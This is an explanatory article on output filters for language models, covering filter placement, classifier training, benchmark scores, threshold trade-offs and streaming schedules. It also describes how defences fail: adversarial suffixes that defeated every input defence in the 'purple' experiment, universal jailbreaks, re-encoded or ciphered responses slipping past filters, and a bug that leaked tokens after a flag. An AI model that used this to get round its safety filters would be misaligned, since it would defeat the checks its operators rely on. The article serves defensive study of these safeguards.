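# Filtering the output of language models, and why re-encoded text gets past the filter

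## What an output filter does and where it sits

An output filter checks the text a language model writes and blocks, cuts or withdraws any that breaks a policy. A language model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude, takes a prompt and writes a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The filter is separate software. It can be a list of forbidden words, a small classifier or a second language model. Its policy can cover anything from insults and leaked personal data to instructions for making weapons. A model whose responses go through such a filter is called a guarded model.

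Word lists filtered posts on internet forums long before chatbots existed. OpenAI's Moderation API (2022) gave developers a trained classifier that sorts text into categories such as hate speech or self-harm, and Meta's Llama Guard (2023) used a language model for the same task. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) treats both as typical of filters that wrap around a model from outside. Later filters follow the same pattern. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, Roblox Guard 1.0, which was built by further training an existing Llama model to judge both prompts and responses.

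### One request, from prompt to display

AWS, Amazon's cloud division, rents out language models through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the steps in checking a request. Suppose a customer types a question into a shop's chatbot that runs on Bedrock. Bedrock checks the prompt against every policy the shop has switched on, in parallel to save time. If the prompt violates a policy, Bedrock discards the model's output and the customer gets a message that the shop wrote in advance. If the prompt passes, Bedrock checks the model's response, then returns it unchanged, replaces it with the prepared message, or masks the offending details.

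Charges follow the same order, so the shop pays only for the first check if the prompt is blocked, but for both checks and the generated text if the response is blocked.

Many chatbots show a response while the model is still writing it, and a filter can check the text as it is written. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, with an input classifier that reads only what the user sends and an output-only classifier that reads only what the model writes. The output-only classifier scores the response again at every token, and the system halts the response once a score goes over a set limit. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the conversation that produced it.

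Who operates the filter varies too. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls that act while a model is running, describes Bedrock's filter as a paid layer that customers configure. It describes Google's Vertex AI as having adjustable filters and a few that customers cannot change, such as the one for child sexual abuse material. OpenAI's moderation service is a free endpoint that a developer calls before or after the main request. It does not protect an application if the developer never calls it or ignores the result.

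### Refusal training and filtering

A chatbot can decline a request without a filter because developers train the model to refuse. This training changes the model, and the refusal is text that the model writes. A filter leaves the model unchanged and acts on the text. Users may not notice the difference, since they get no answer either way, but software can detect it. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal by the model arrives as an ordinary text response, while a refusal by a classifier ends the response with a machine-readable code.

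A model's trained refusals and an output filter fail separately, which is the main reason for having both. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes three layers of protection against cyber misuse: refusals trained into the model, system-level classifiers, and detection of abuse after the fact. In OpenAI's own tests, using jailbreaks it chose (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), Astra refused 91.5% of requests for disallowed cyber assistance, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large gain from training, but it still leaves about one attempt in twelve for the other layers to catch.

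A filter is also easier to change. An operator can replace one overnight without touching the model, whereas teaching the model to refuse something new takes another round of training. The drawback of keeping the filter separate is that anyone who downloads a model with open weights gets its refusal training but not the original operator's filter.

### The general form of a filter

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, wrote down what all these systems have in common. Let $P$ be the set of strings that the provider permits. A filter is a function $f$ that leaves a permitted string alone and swaps any other string for a replacement:

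$$f(x) = x \ \text{ for } x \in P, \qquad f(x) = x' \ \text{ for } x \notin P.$$

The replacement $x'$ must also be a permitted string, such as "I am unable to answer". Then nothing outside $P$ can reach the user, provided the filter can determine whether $x$ belongs to $P$.

Most of the difficulty comes from that proviso. Glukhov and colleagues distinguish syntactic rules from semantic ones. A program can check a syntactic rule, such as "The response contains no slur from this list", by looking for a pattern. Checking a semantic rule, such as "The response gives no instructions for an illegal act", requires judging what the response means. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves that for some semantic policies, no algorithm can do this without error.

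The formula also takes only $x$ as input. An exchange classifier needs a second argument, the conversation, because the same sentence can be harmless or harmful depending on what came before it. For example, "Add two spoons of the vanilla" is baking advice unless the user and the model have agreed that "vanilla" stands for something else.

In practice, a filter estimates whether a text belongs to $P$. A classifier gives the text a score, often a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the text is to be harmful, and the system blocks text that scores above a threshold the operator picks. Some products use coarser steps, such as Microsoft's Azure service, which sorts text into four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) for each of four kinds of harm.

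A filter can make two kinds of error at any threshold. A false positive is permitted text that the filter blocks, such as an answer to a nurse who asks about the maximum dose of a painkiller. A missed detection is forbidden text that the filter lets through. For a given classifier, a lower threshold means fewer missed detections but more false positives. Operators can estimate false positives from ordinary traffic. Anthropic, for example, measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries over a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Missed detections are harder to count because users who obtain forbidden text have no reason to report it.

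The error rate also depends on the subject. *Refusals and fallback* warns that legitimate security work can trigger Anthropic's cyber classifier. As of September 2026, if a refusal comes before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in categories where it measures few false positives. These include biology but not cybersecurity, which suggests that classifiers have more trouble telling attack from defence in cybersecurity.

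### What can happen on a flag

The replacement $x'$ in the formula is only one of several responses to a flag, and operators combine them:

- The system refuses outright, and the user sees a prepared message or an empty reply with a code.
- It stops the stream partway. Anthropic tells developers to discard the fragment that has already arrived, so the application may have to withdraw text that its user has begun to read.
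- It deletes a passage and keeps the rest. In AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* this option exists only for sensitive information: a tag such as {NAME} takes the place of the person's name.
- It holds the response back. OpenAI may delay a streamed response while further checks run, and if they fail, no token appears.
- It tries again. The system can draw new responses from the same model until one passes, or hand the request to a different model, as Anthropic's interface can do automatically.
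- It passes the case to a stronger classifier. In the later system of Cunningham and colleagues a cheap classifier screens everything, and its flag leads to a closer check instead of a refusal, so it can afford to be wrong more often.
- It only records the flag. AWS calls this detect mode and Microsoft annotate mode, and operators use it to see how a filter would behave before they let it block anything.

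Deleting a passage and withdrawing a message are both forms of redaction, the removal of text the model has already generated. OpenAI may also act beyond the single response, cutting off an individual user after what it calls a high-confidence violation and an entire organisation after repeated ones.

### The user who wants the content

Some filters protect users from text they never asked for. A children's tutoring app, for example, needs one in case the model produces something crude. The user there isn't trying to get past the filter, and disguised text is hardly a problem because a scrambled insult would look like gibberish to a child.

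The harder case, and the one that matters for disguised text, is a user who wants the forbidden content, can phrase prompts in any way, and can decode the response. Glukhov and colleagues account for this in their formal argument by treating an encoded version of a forbidden response as forbidden too, as long as the recipient knows how to reverse the encoding. The text's appearance doesn't matter if such a user can recover the forbidden content from it.

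Sharma and colleagues describe the same adversary in terms of the potential harm. They worry most about non-experts who want help with a long and dangerous technical process. Such people need correct, detailed answers to nearly all of their questions, so the paper concentrates on universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on most or all harmful questions in a domain. Non-experts also lack the knowledge to notice when an answer is wrong. Someone who can reverse a cipher may be unable to repair a chemical error that the model made while writing in it.

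### Why check the response and not just the prompt

An input check can stop a request before the user sees any output, but it judges only the prompt, and the harm lies in the output. It may block an alarming prompt that would have produced a harmless answer, or pass an ordinary one that produces a dangerous answer. Glukhov and colleagues point out that when a prompt contains instructions that work like a program, running the model may be the only way to learn the outcome.

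The attacker chooses every character of the prompt and so can tune it directly against an input check. To get past an output check, the attacker has to make the model write a response that is both useful and able to pass. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a design for protecting AI agents, notes that an output check can still block a response after an attack has influenced the agent. An input check is still useful alongside an output check. Sharma and colleagues used theirs to block prompts that try to get around the output classifier, for example by setting up a code.

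In *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024) split every defence into a definition of unsafe output and a mechanism that enforces it. A failure can come from either part. To test enforcement alone, they chose a definition that leaves no room for dispute, under which a response is unsafe if and only if it contains the string "purple" or "Purple". They then generated 3,552 questions that invite the word and tried to stop three models of about seven billion parameters each from writing it.

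The researchers trained the models on examples of good and bad responses, and later on examples that included attacks. They also added three input defences: rewording the prompt, showing the model sample refusals, and rejecting prompts whose text looked statistically odd. They then attacked each defence, mainly with an automated search for a string of characters that, when added to a question, makes the model begin its answer with the forbidden word. Where a defence held, they adapted the attack to it.

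| Defence | "Purple" avoided, ordinary questions | "Purple" avoided, most effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on preferred responses | 100% | at most 3.5% |
| Further training on attacks | 99.3–100% | 0–8.7% |
| Rewording the prompt | 100% | 10.2–37.5% |
| Sample refusals in the prompt | 100% | 0–6.7% |
| Rejecting odd-looking prompts | 100% | 0–24.2% |

(Ranges run across the three models.)

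Each defence looked close to perfect until someone who knew how it worked attacked it. Searching the finished response for the string doesn't have this weakness, because the search applies the definition itself, regardless of the prompt. The models are small and old by now, and the percentages can't be used to predict how a current system would perform, but the argument doesn't depend on them. An input check has to predict what the model will write, and an attacker can exploit differences between the prediction and the actual output. Even an output check needs sound engineering around it. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a response.

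Kim and colleagues then turned to real safety benchmarks, including one that counts a response as toxic if Perspective API, an automated toxicity detector, scores it above 0.5. When they used the same detector to filter the models' output, measured toxicity fell to zero for all five models tested, from 41% for GPT-4, with no loss on a standard reading test. They acknowledge that this is less impressive than it sounds. The same program filtered and scored the responses, so the result shows that the filter enforced the benchmark's definition of toxicity perfectly, but it doesn't show whether that definition was any good. With a different benchmark's classifier as the filter, the system rejected 64.3% of one model's answers on the reading test, and the model's score fell from 51.7 to 16.8.

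So checking the output largely solves enforcement, and the main difficulty becomes defining what to block. In the purple experiment, one of the trained models was asked what colour red and blue make. It avoided the word "purple" and replied that the result is a colour intermediate between the two. A search for "purple" wouldn't catch that answer, though it tells the person who asked most of what they wanted to know.

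## How the classifier is trained and where its threshold is set

A filter that searches for the word "purple" needs no training, because its rule can be written directly as code. Most policies concern the meaning of text, so developers define what to block in ordinary language and train a classifier on examples of text that should and should not be blocked. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025, are one example, though the paper omits some details to keep the system secure.

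Anthropic built a prototype classifier to block content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then an improved version that covered only chemical weapons. It published the rules for the second version and how much compute it takes to run.

### From written rules to training examples

Training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English that sorts content into harmful and harmless. The harmful list for chemical weapons is short. It covers acquiring, producing, formulating and delivering the chemicals in Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which the treaty controls most strictly, and evading the checks on ordering them. The harmless list has more than a hundred entries, including high-school lab procedures and making a sandwich.

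A language model then wrote the examples. An ordinary chatbot would refuse to write about weapons, so the team used a "helpful-only" model, which Anthropic trains to answer whether or not the answer is harmful. It wrote questions for the categories in both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Even this model sometimes refused, and a refusal labeled "harmful" would teach the classifier to treat refusals as harmful, so another model searched for refusals and removed them.

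Next the team created more examples by rewriting the existing ones without changing their meaning. Programs translated and paraphrased them, varied the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), wrapped them in known jailbreak techniques, and combined these changes. Each new version kept its original label, so a harmful answer translated into French was still labeled harmful. Training on the same content in many forms should make the classifier depend less on any one wording. In the team's tests, training on more kinds of rewriting generally improved detection. No list of rewritings is complete, but the system also blocked most test attacks that used forms absent from its training.

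Automated red teaming supplied further examples for the prototype. A helpful-only model received descriptions of known jailbreaks, outlined a long conversation and filled in the outline stage by stage. A program then tried each attack on a target system and kept those that produced harmful text. Many of these attacks didn't get an answer to the original question, and training on all of them made the classifiers worse and more likely to refuse. The team therefore kept only attacks whose result resembled a direct answer, and balanced them with about as many harmless questions on the same subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. The attacks and harmless questions together made up less than 2% of the training data. The chemical-weapons version left out the harmless questions, because in early experiments they were so close to the harmful categories that they made the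 boundary less clear.

The last ingredient is a pool of harmless text. Anthropic collected it from outside contractors and did not use its customers' conversations.

The team then fine-tuned a language model, which means they continued its training, using the examples. They started from a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had been trained to predict text but not yet to behave as an assistant. Versions with assistant training made worse classifiers, probably because that training had already taught them a standard of harm that conflicted with the constitution's. For instance, a model trained to avoid all talk of explosives must unlearn that to apply a rule that covers only chemical weapons.

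The input classifier receives the conversation in a template and completes a sentence with its verdict on whether the conversation contains chemical-weapons information or an attempt to teach the model a code. The output-only classifier uses an added layer to score each token. Sentence completion was more accurate for both classifiers, but the team accepted lower accuracy in the output-only classifier because the added layer made streaming simpler.

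### Why the rules also list permitted content

Sharma and colleagues tested what the harmless list contributes by training classifiers without the examples generated from it. These classifiers still had the contractors' pool of harmless text. Putting the examples back improved robustness by more than 40%.

Harmless examples help a classifier catch harmful text because they affect how low the team can set the threshold. The team sets it by counting how many harmless queries the system blocks. If a classifier gives high scores to ordinary chemistry homework, the team has to raise the threshold to let the homework through, and more harmful text then passes too. A classifier that separates homework from weapons work can run at a lower threshold.

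Some harmless entries seem to have been written to keep the classifier from relying on single phrases. "Purification of natural gas" and "scaling up production of agriculture" each attach a phrase from the harmful list to an innocent subject, so the classifier can't succeed by reacting to "purification" alone. Other entries cover crimes outside chemistry, such as phishing and making fake IDs. They count as harmless here because this classifier is meant to detect only harmful chemistry, and the guarded model's own training handles other crimes. Sharma and colleagues removed the harmless chemistry, the other crimes and the everyday subjects in turn. Each removal made the classifiers worse, most clearly the output-only classifier.

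The list can also be used to correct a classifier's mistakes. In preliminary experiments, the team found subjects that a classifier wrongly blocked, added them as harmless categories and retrained it, which reduced false positives. The prototype, whose developers had put robustness first, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. A larger harmless list, new thresholds and more varied training data reduced the figure to about 1.74% for a classifier with the prototype's broader rules.

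### Open guard models and what F1 measures

Anthropic keeps its classifiers private, but other developers publish theirs for anyone to download. Llama Guard 4 comes from Meta, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, and Qwen3Guard from Alibaba's Qwen team. These classifiers cover a wide range of harms instead of one kind of weapon.

Contrast between similar-looking texts also matters in training these classifiers. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes 86,759 training items, including harmless prompts that only sound dangerous, in the style of "How to kill a Python process?" (a question about stopping a computer program). The researchers also collected both refusals and compliant answers to the same prompts. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen team, 2025) gives the pair "How to make a bomb" and "How to make a cake", which keeps the guard from treating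 "make" as a warning sign. Its training set has 1.19 million examples. The team took unsafe answers from a base model, which has had no safety training, and had several larger Qwen models vote on the labels.

The Qwen team also found that a guard became more permissive about borderline text when they doubled the ratio of safe to unsafe training examples from an even split. They used this to train one strict and one loose model on half the data, then ran both on the other half and labeled any text the two disagreed on "controversial". An operator of Qwen3Guard can treat controversial text as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

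Researchers usually compare guards by their F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful texts that the guard catches. With precision $P$ and recall $R$,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of harmful texts the guard flags, $FP$ the number of harmless texts it flags, and $FN$ the number of harmful texts it misses. The score is low if either precision or recall is low. It is still easy to overrate. On a test set that is half harmful, a guard that flags everything has 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 67%.

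In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the open guards and their own guard on five sets of labelled responses. Each guard read the complete response before judging it.

| F1, % | Llama Guard 4 | WildGuard | Qwen3Guard | SentGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 69.8 | 83.8 | 84.3 | 81.2 |
| Safe-RLHF | 86.3 | 92.3 | 93.2 | 92.5 |
| XSTest | 89.0 | 94.7 | 92.3 | 91.2 |
| WildGuardTest | 66.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 80.0 |
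| StreamSafe | 91.0 | 95.4 | 95.3 | 98.7 |
| Average | 80.6 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 88.7 |

SentGuard's narrow lead depends on StreamSafe, which its developers built and also used to train it. Without StreamSafe, the averages are 86.8 for Qwen3Guard, 86.5 for WildGuard, 86.2 for SentGuard and 78.0 for Llama Guard 4. The top three are too close to rank. GPT-5.5, a far larger general-purpose model that the team did not train for the task, averaged 86.1 across all five sets.

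Scores for the same guard can differ widely between papers. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives Llama Guard 4 an F1 of 42.5 on Safe-RLHF, while Yu and colleagues found 86.3. The two teams' scores agree to within about a point on BeaverTails, XSTest and WildGuardTest. For Safe-RLHF, they probably used different samples or different labels. A larger share of harmful responses in the sample raises F1 even if the guard hasn't changed.

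F1 also doesn't show which kind of error a guard makes. WildGuard's F1 on BeaverTails is 14 points higher than Llama Guard 4's. But when Yu and colleagues fed the guards the same responses sentence by sentence, WildGuard flagged 23.8% of the safe ones at some point, while Llama Guard 4 flagged only 6.4%. A company that strongly wants to avoid interrupting its customers might reasonably choose Llama Guard 4.

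The labels are uncertain. Rao and colleagues had three people judge each response in WildGuardTest, and their agreement on whether a response was harmful was 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When people disagree this much, a gap of a point or two between guards' scores means little.

A guard can also score lower because its policy differs from the test's. On ToxicChat, a set of user prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard scores 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose. On Aegis, another set of prompts, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose. The Qwen team's headline averages use the better mode's score for each test set, which an operator can't do with live traffic.

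### PARDEN: repeating instead of classifying

In 2024, one way to filter output without training a guard was to show a model its own response and ask whether the text was harmful, but this worked poorly. Zhang, Zhang and Foerster (2024), in *PARDEN, Can You Repeat That?*, suggested that this was because safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which is a different task from classifying text as harmful or harmless. Their method, PARDEN, instead asks the model to repeat the response.

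The system places the finished response in a new prompt, with a few examples of text being repeated, and the model either copies the response or refuses. A program compares the output with the original response using BLEU, a measure of word overlap developed for machine translation. If the overlap is below a threshold, the response is classified as harmful. The new prompt doesn't contain the attacker's wording, and the model can read the whole response before it starts to write. In the original exchange, it might have begun with "Sure, here's how" and continued from there.

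Harmless responses had an average overlap of 0.946 with their copies, and harmful ones 0.435. Zhang and colleagues compared PARDEN with the direct question on Llama 2, a small open model from Meta, with both methods set to catch 90% of harmful responses. The direct question wrongly flagged 24.8% of harmless responses, and PARDEN 2.0%. Copying only the first 60 tokens worked as well as copying everything, which reduces the computation needed for long responses.

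PARDEN depends on the repeating model refusing to copy harmful text. Mistral-7B, which had little or no safety training, copied harmful text as readily as harmless text. In four of five tests with Mistral-7B, PARDEN had to flag every harmless response to catch 90% of the harmful ones. The method also missed texts that are harmful only because of their purpose, such as fake product reviews. Models also copied gibberish badly, so PARDEN might flag a response in cipher whatever its content.

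### Setting the threshold

Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the input classifier and the output-only classifier, and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within limits on wrong refusals. The limits included at most 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT chats, and at most 5 points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals. For their later classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues aimed for a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat.

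Such limits sound strict, but harmful exchanges are rare, and a small percentage of a large number can swamp them. Here is an illustration with invented traffic. Suppose a service handles $N$ = 1,000,000 exchanges, of which $h$ = 100 are harmful, and its filter catches a share $r$ = 95% of the harmful ones. If $q$ is the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{r\,h}{r\,h + q\,(N-h)}.$$

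For $q$, we use the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured and the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured a year later, and we assume both consist entirely of false positives.

| False-positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |

At the higher false-positive rate, about one flag in 41 is correct, and at the lower rate about one in six. Better detection would hardly change the share of flags that are correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise it only from 16% to 17%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to just under 0.01%. The share also depends on the amount of harmful traffic, which operators don't know. With 1,000 harmful exchanges instead of 100, about two thirds of the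 flags would be correct at the 0.05% rate.

This share determines what an operator can safely do with a flag. Refusing 500 harmless messages in a million is a modest nuisance, and the users can rephrase. Closing an account after a single flag would be wrong five times out of six, which is a good reason to require repeated flags, or a second, more careful check, before doing anything drastic.

The example also shows that a benchmark score predicts little about performance on live traffic. Because nearly all of this traffic is harmless, the filter with 0.05% false positives would have an F1 of about 27%, and the filter with 0.38% would have an F1 of about 5%. PARDEN's false positive rate of 2.0% is far lower than the 24.8% it is compared with, but it would still mean about 20,000 wrong blocks.

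### What the 2025 system cost, and who paid

The 0.38% is the percentage-point increase in refusals over Claude 3.5 Sonnet without classifiers. Sharma and colleagues measured it on 5,000 conversations drawn at random from Claude.ai, so it amounts to about 19 conversations. With so few cases, the true figure could plausibly be between 0.2 and 0.6 points. The team also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet in three ways to act as the classifier, and each version caused more extra refusals and cost more to run.

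The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Sharma and colleagues calculated this from a sample of 1,000 exchanges and Anthropic's prices for each size of model. The average input was 19,323 tokens long and the average response only 607, so nearly all of the classifiers' computation went to processing what users sent. Anthropic initially pays the added cost, but customers may eventually pay it through higher prices.

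In 1,000 harmless WildChat conversations about chemistry, Claude refused 3.6% and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the share they added in general traffic. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of much harder questions written by experts. So the filter would rarely affect a student doing homework but might block a research chemist every day. Sharma and colleagues think the classifier was too weak to follow advanced chemistry. Larger classifiers did make fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, but they cost more to run.

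The later rate of 0.05% counts every refusal, including any that were justified. Most of the drop from 0.38% must come from changes other than the newer design, such as the training data, the thresholds or the traffic. When Cunningham and colleagues trained a new system on the older 2025 design, it refused just 0.073% of production traffic. Scientists may still get more than their share of the refusals. The newer system includes a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, and in tests it flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

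## When the filter acts: before, during or after display

A filter can correctly flag forbidden text too late to keep it from the user. How much the user has read by then depends on the schedule, the points in a response at which the filter runs. In the notation of Yu and colleagues, a response has $T$ tokens. A filter that waits for the end runs once, at token $T$. A filter that checks every token runs $T$ times, and one that checks sentences runs at the end of each sentence. Some systems instead display text immediately and check it afterward.

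### What the user has seen when the flag comes

If the system holds back the whole response until the filter has checked it, the user sees none of the text before the filter can flag it. The filter can also check the full text at once. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes this behaviour for developers who ask Azure for a response in one piece. A filtered response normally comes back empty, although in rare cases part of a long one is returned. The drawback is that the user has to wait for the whole response, and longer responses take longer.

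A system that checks each token can display text almost immediately, and Anthropic's output-only classifier was designed to allow this. By the time the classifier flags the output, the user has seen everything up to that point. That text may include some of the forbidden content, because a classifier often has to process part of it before the score crosses the threshold.

A system can also collect the text in a short buffer and release each sentence once the filter has passed it. If the filter flags a sentence, the user has seen the earlier sentences but none of the flagged one. Azure's default for streamed responses is similar, but it divides the text by buffer size instead of by sentence, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*. Amazon's Bedrock also holds back one or more chunks by default while it scans them. This adds some delay, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response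 behavior to filter content*.

Displaying text before checking it avoids the delay, but by the time the filter flags a violation, the user has seen it and whatever came after it. Azure offers this as an option called Asynchronous Filter, and Microsoft guarantees a signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At the usual estimate of four characters per token in English, a 160-token response has roughly 640 characters, so a short answer could be fully displayed before the signal arrives.

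### Predicting the whole text from its beginning

Checking a response while the model writes it requires a classifier that can judge unfinished text. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to predict, from the first part of a text, whether the whole text would be harmful. They added a layer, called a value head, that turns the classifier's internal state at token $t$ into a number $z_t$. The sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts this number into a score between 0 and 1.

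Each training text has a label $y$, which is 1 if the full text is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The classifier makes a prediction $p_t$ at every token, and training reduces the sum of the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p_t), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y, p) = -y \ln p - (1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

The second formula, binary cross-entropy, gives a small penalty when the prediction is close to the label and a very large one when it is close to the opposite label. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the ordinary penalty for failing to predict the next token. Sharma and colleagues kept it, with weight $\lambda$, as a regulariser, which makes the classifier less likely to fit its training examples too closely.

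In this scheme, every opening of a harmful text has the label "harmful", even the single word "The". The classifier doesn't learn that "The" is dangerous, because many harmless texts begin with it too. The loss is lowest when the score for an opening equals the share of training texts with that opening that are harmful. If 30 of 100 training texts that begin "First, heat the" are harmful, the best score for those words is 0.3. The score should rise or fall as the text becomes more specific.

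The simplest choice for $p_t$ is the score at that token, $\sigma(z_t)$. But a system that has stopped a response can't undo that, however harmless the rest would have been. Suppose the four tokens of a harmless text score 0.1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would stop at the second token. The loss for this text is about 2.0, and the 0.8 counts only once.

Sharma and colleagues therefore also used the cumulative maximum, the highest score so far. The predictions in the example become 0.1, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, and the loss rises to about 4.9, which better reflects the damage done by one false alarm. This improved the classifier's performance. It could also make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. The team began with the plain score and moved gradually to the maximum:

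$$p_t = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_t) + \omega \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau),$$

where $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

### Detecting harm or forecasting it

Another way to train such a classifier is to label the point in each response where the harm begins. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the version of Qwen3Guard that checks every token, was trained on responses labelled safe up to a certain token and unsafe or controversial from there on. In *Predict, Don't React*, Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) object that these labels are expensive to make and depend on how a particular model splits text into tokens. Their own guard, StreamGuard, instead forecasts what is likely to come next.

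To produce a training target for an unfinished response, four language models each write four continuations. An existing guard scores all 16 completed responses, and the target is the average score. If four continuations are clearly harmful and the rest clearly harmless, the target is 0.25. Sharma and colleagues' labels depend on the one ending each training text happens to have. Averaging over 16 endings reduces the effect of an unusual one but takes far more computation.

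Kavumba and colleagues compared the two guards on 813 unsafe responses in which annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of that sentence.

| Guard (8 billion parameters) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

StreamGuard flagged about 22 more responses in time. Both guards wrongly flagged about 4.5% of the harmless responses in XSTest, a set full of alarming but innocent wording, so the gain didn't come from flagging more of everything. But the result isn't fully independent, because the guard that scored the continuations was another version of Qwen3Guard and the 813 responses come from the Qwen team's own test set. StreamGuard may have learned some of that team's judgments about what is unsafe as well as how to forecast.

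Using the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average makes the forecast more cautious. With this change, 95.1% of flags came on time, but false positives on XSTest rose to 6.8%.

Whether a flag comes in time depends on when the system displays the text. If the system shows each token as it arrives, the user has already read a harmful sentence by the time the filter flags it at the end. Holding the sentence in a buffer until then lets the filter hide all of it.

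### SentGuard and its early flags

SentGuard uses such a buffer. It checks the response so far while the guarded model generates the next piece, and the user sees only pieces that have passed. Yu and colleagues call these pieces sentences, but a piece ends at any comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark and averages about ten tokens. The splitting program has no special rule for decimals or computer code, so it would split "3.5 grams" after the decimal point.

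The researchers fed complete responses from five test sets to SentGuard and other guards, one piece at a time. They counted how many unsafe responses each guard flagged within the first two pieces, and how many safe responses it flagged at any point. SentGuard caught 90.5% of the unsafe responses this early and wrongly flagged 7.41% of the safe ones. The table gives averages across the test sets, first with and then without StreamSafe, which also supplied SentGuard's training data.

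| Guard | Caught within two sentences | Safe responses flagged | Caught, without StreamSafe | Safe flagged, without StreamSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% | 90.7% | 8.1% |
| WildGuard | 80.1% | 22.3% | 84.7% | 16.6% |
| Qwen3Guard | 77.9% | 18.5% | 84.3% | 11.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 69.6% | 9.3% | 77.8% | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% | 75.2% | 20.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 58.1% | 11.5% | 65.0% | 7.7% |

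SentGuard still leads in early detection when StreamSafe is removed, but it loses its narrow lead on complete responses. Most of the other guards are weak comparisons for early detection, because WildGuard, Llama Guard 4 and the standard Qwen3Guard were trained to judge complete responses and GPT-5.5 was not trained for the task. Qwen3Guard-Stream is the fairest comparison because its developers designed it for unfinished text. Without StreamSafe, SentGuard's detection rate is 13 percentage points higher than Qwen3Guard-Stream's, at a similar false positive rate.

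Training on unfinished responses explains much of this. When Yu and colleagues trained SentGuard only on complete responses, it caught 61.3% of the unsafe responses in WildGuardTest within two sentences, fewer than WildGuard did. Adding unfinished responses to the training data raised this to 88.7%. The choice of underlying model mattered little on StreamSafe, where four Qwen models of 3 to 30 billion parameters gave almost identical results.

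Two pieces contain only about 20 tokens, often too few for the harmful details to have appeared. SentGuard also reads the user's question, so many of its early flags are probably based on the question and the first signs that the model is complying. An early flag also saves computation, because the guarded model doesn't have to write the rest of the response. SentGuard read between 5% and 27% of an unsafe response before flagging it, depending on the test set.

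The false positives are a more serious problem. A rate of 7.41% is far above the 0.1% that Cunningham and colleagues aimed for on ordinary chats. The rate in normal use would presumably be lower, because the test sets contain many safe answers to alarming questions. But every extra check could wrongly stop a harmless response. If a guard wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless text at each check, and the errors were independent, 16 checks would stop 7.7% of harmless responses and 160 checks would stop 55%. Real errors are not independent, because consecutive checks read almost the same text, but the risk still grows with the number of checks. Qwen3Guard-Stream reduces it by requiring two unsafe verdicts in a row.

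### How long the user waits

Yu and colleagues give formulas for the time from the start of the response to the end of the last check. Let $N$ be the number of tokens, $M$ the number of sentences, $D$ the time per check and $g$ the time the model needs to write a token. Writing the response takes $T_{\text{dec}} = Ng$. The total is then

$$T_{\text{after}} = T_{\text{dec}} + D$$

if a single check follows the complete response,

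$$T_{\text{block}} = T_{\text{dec}} + MD$$

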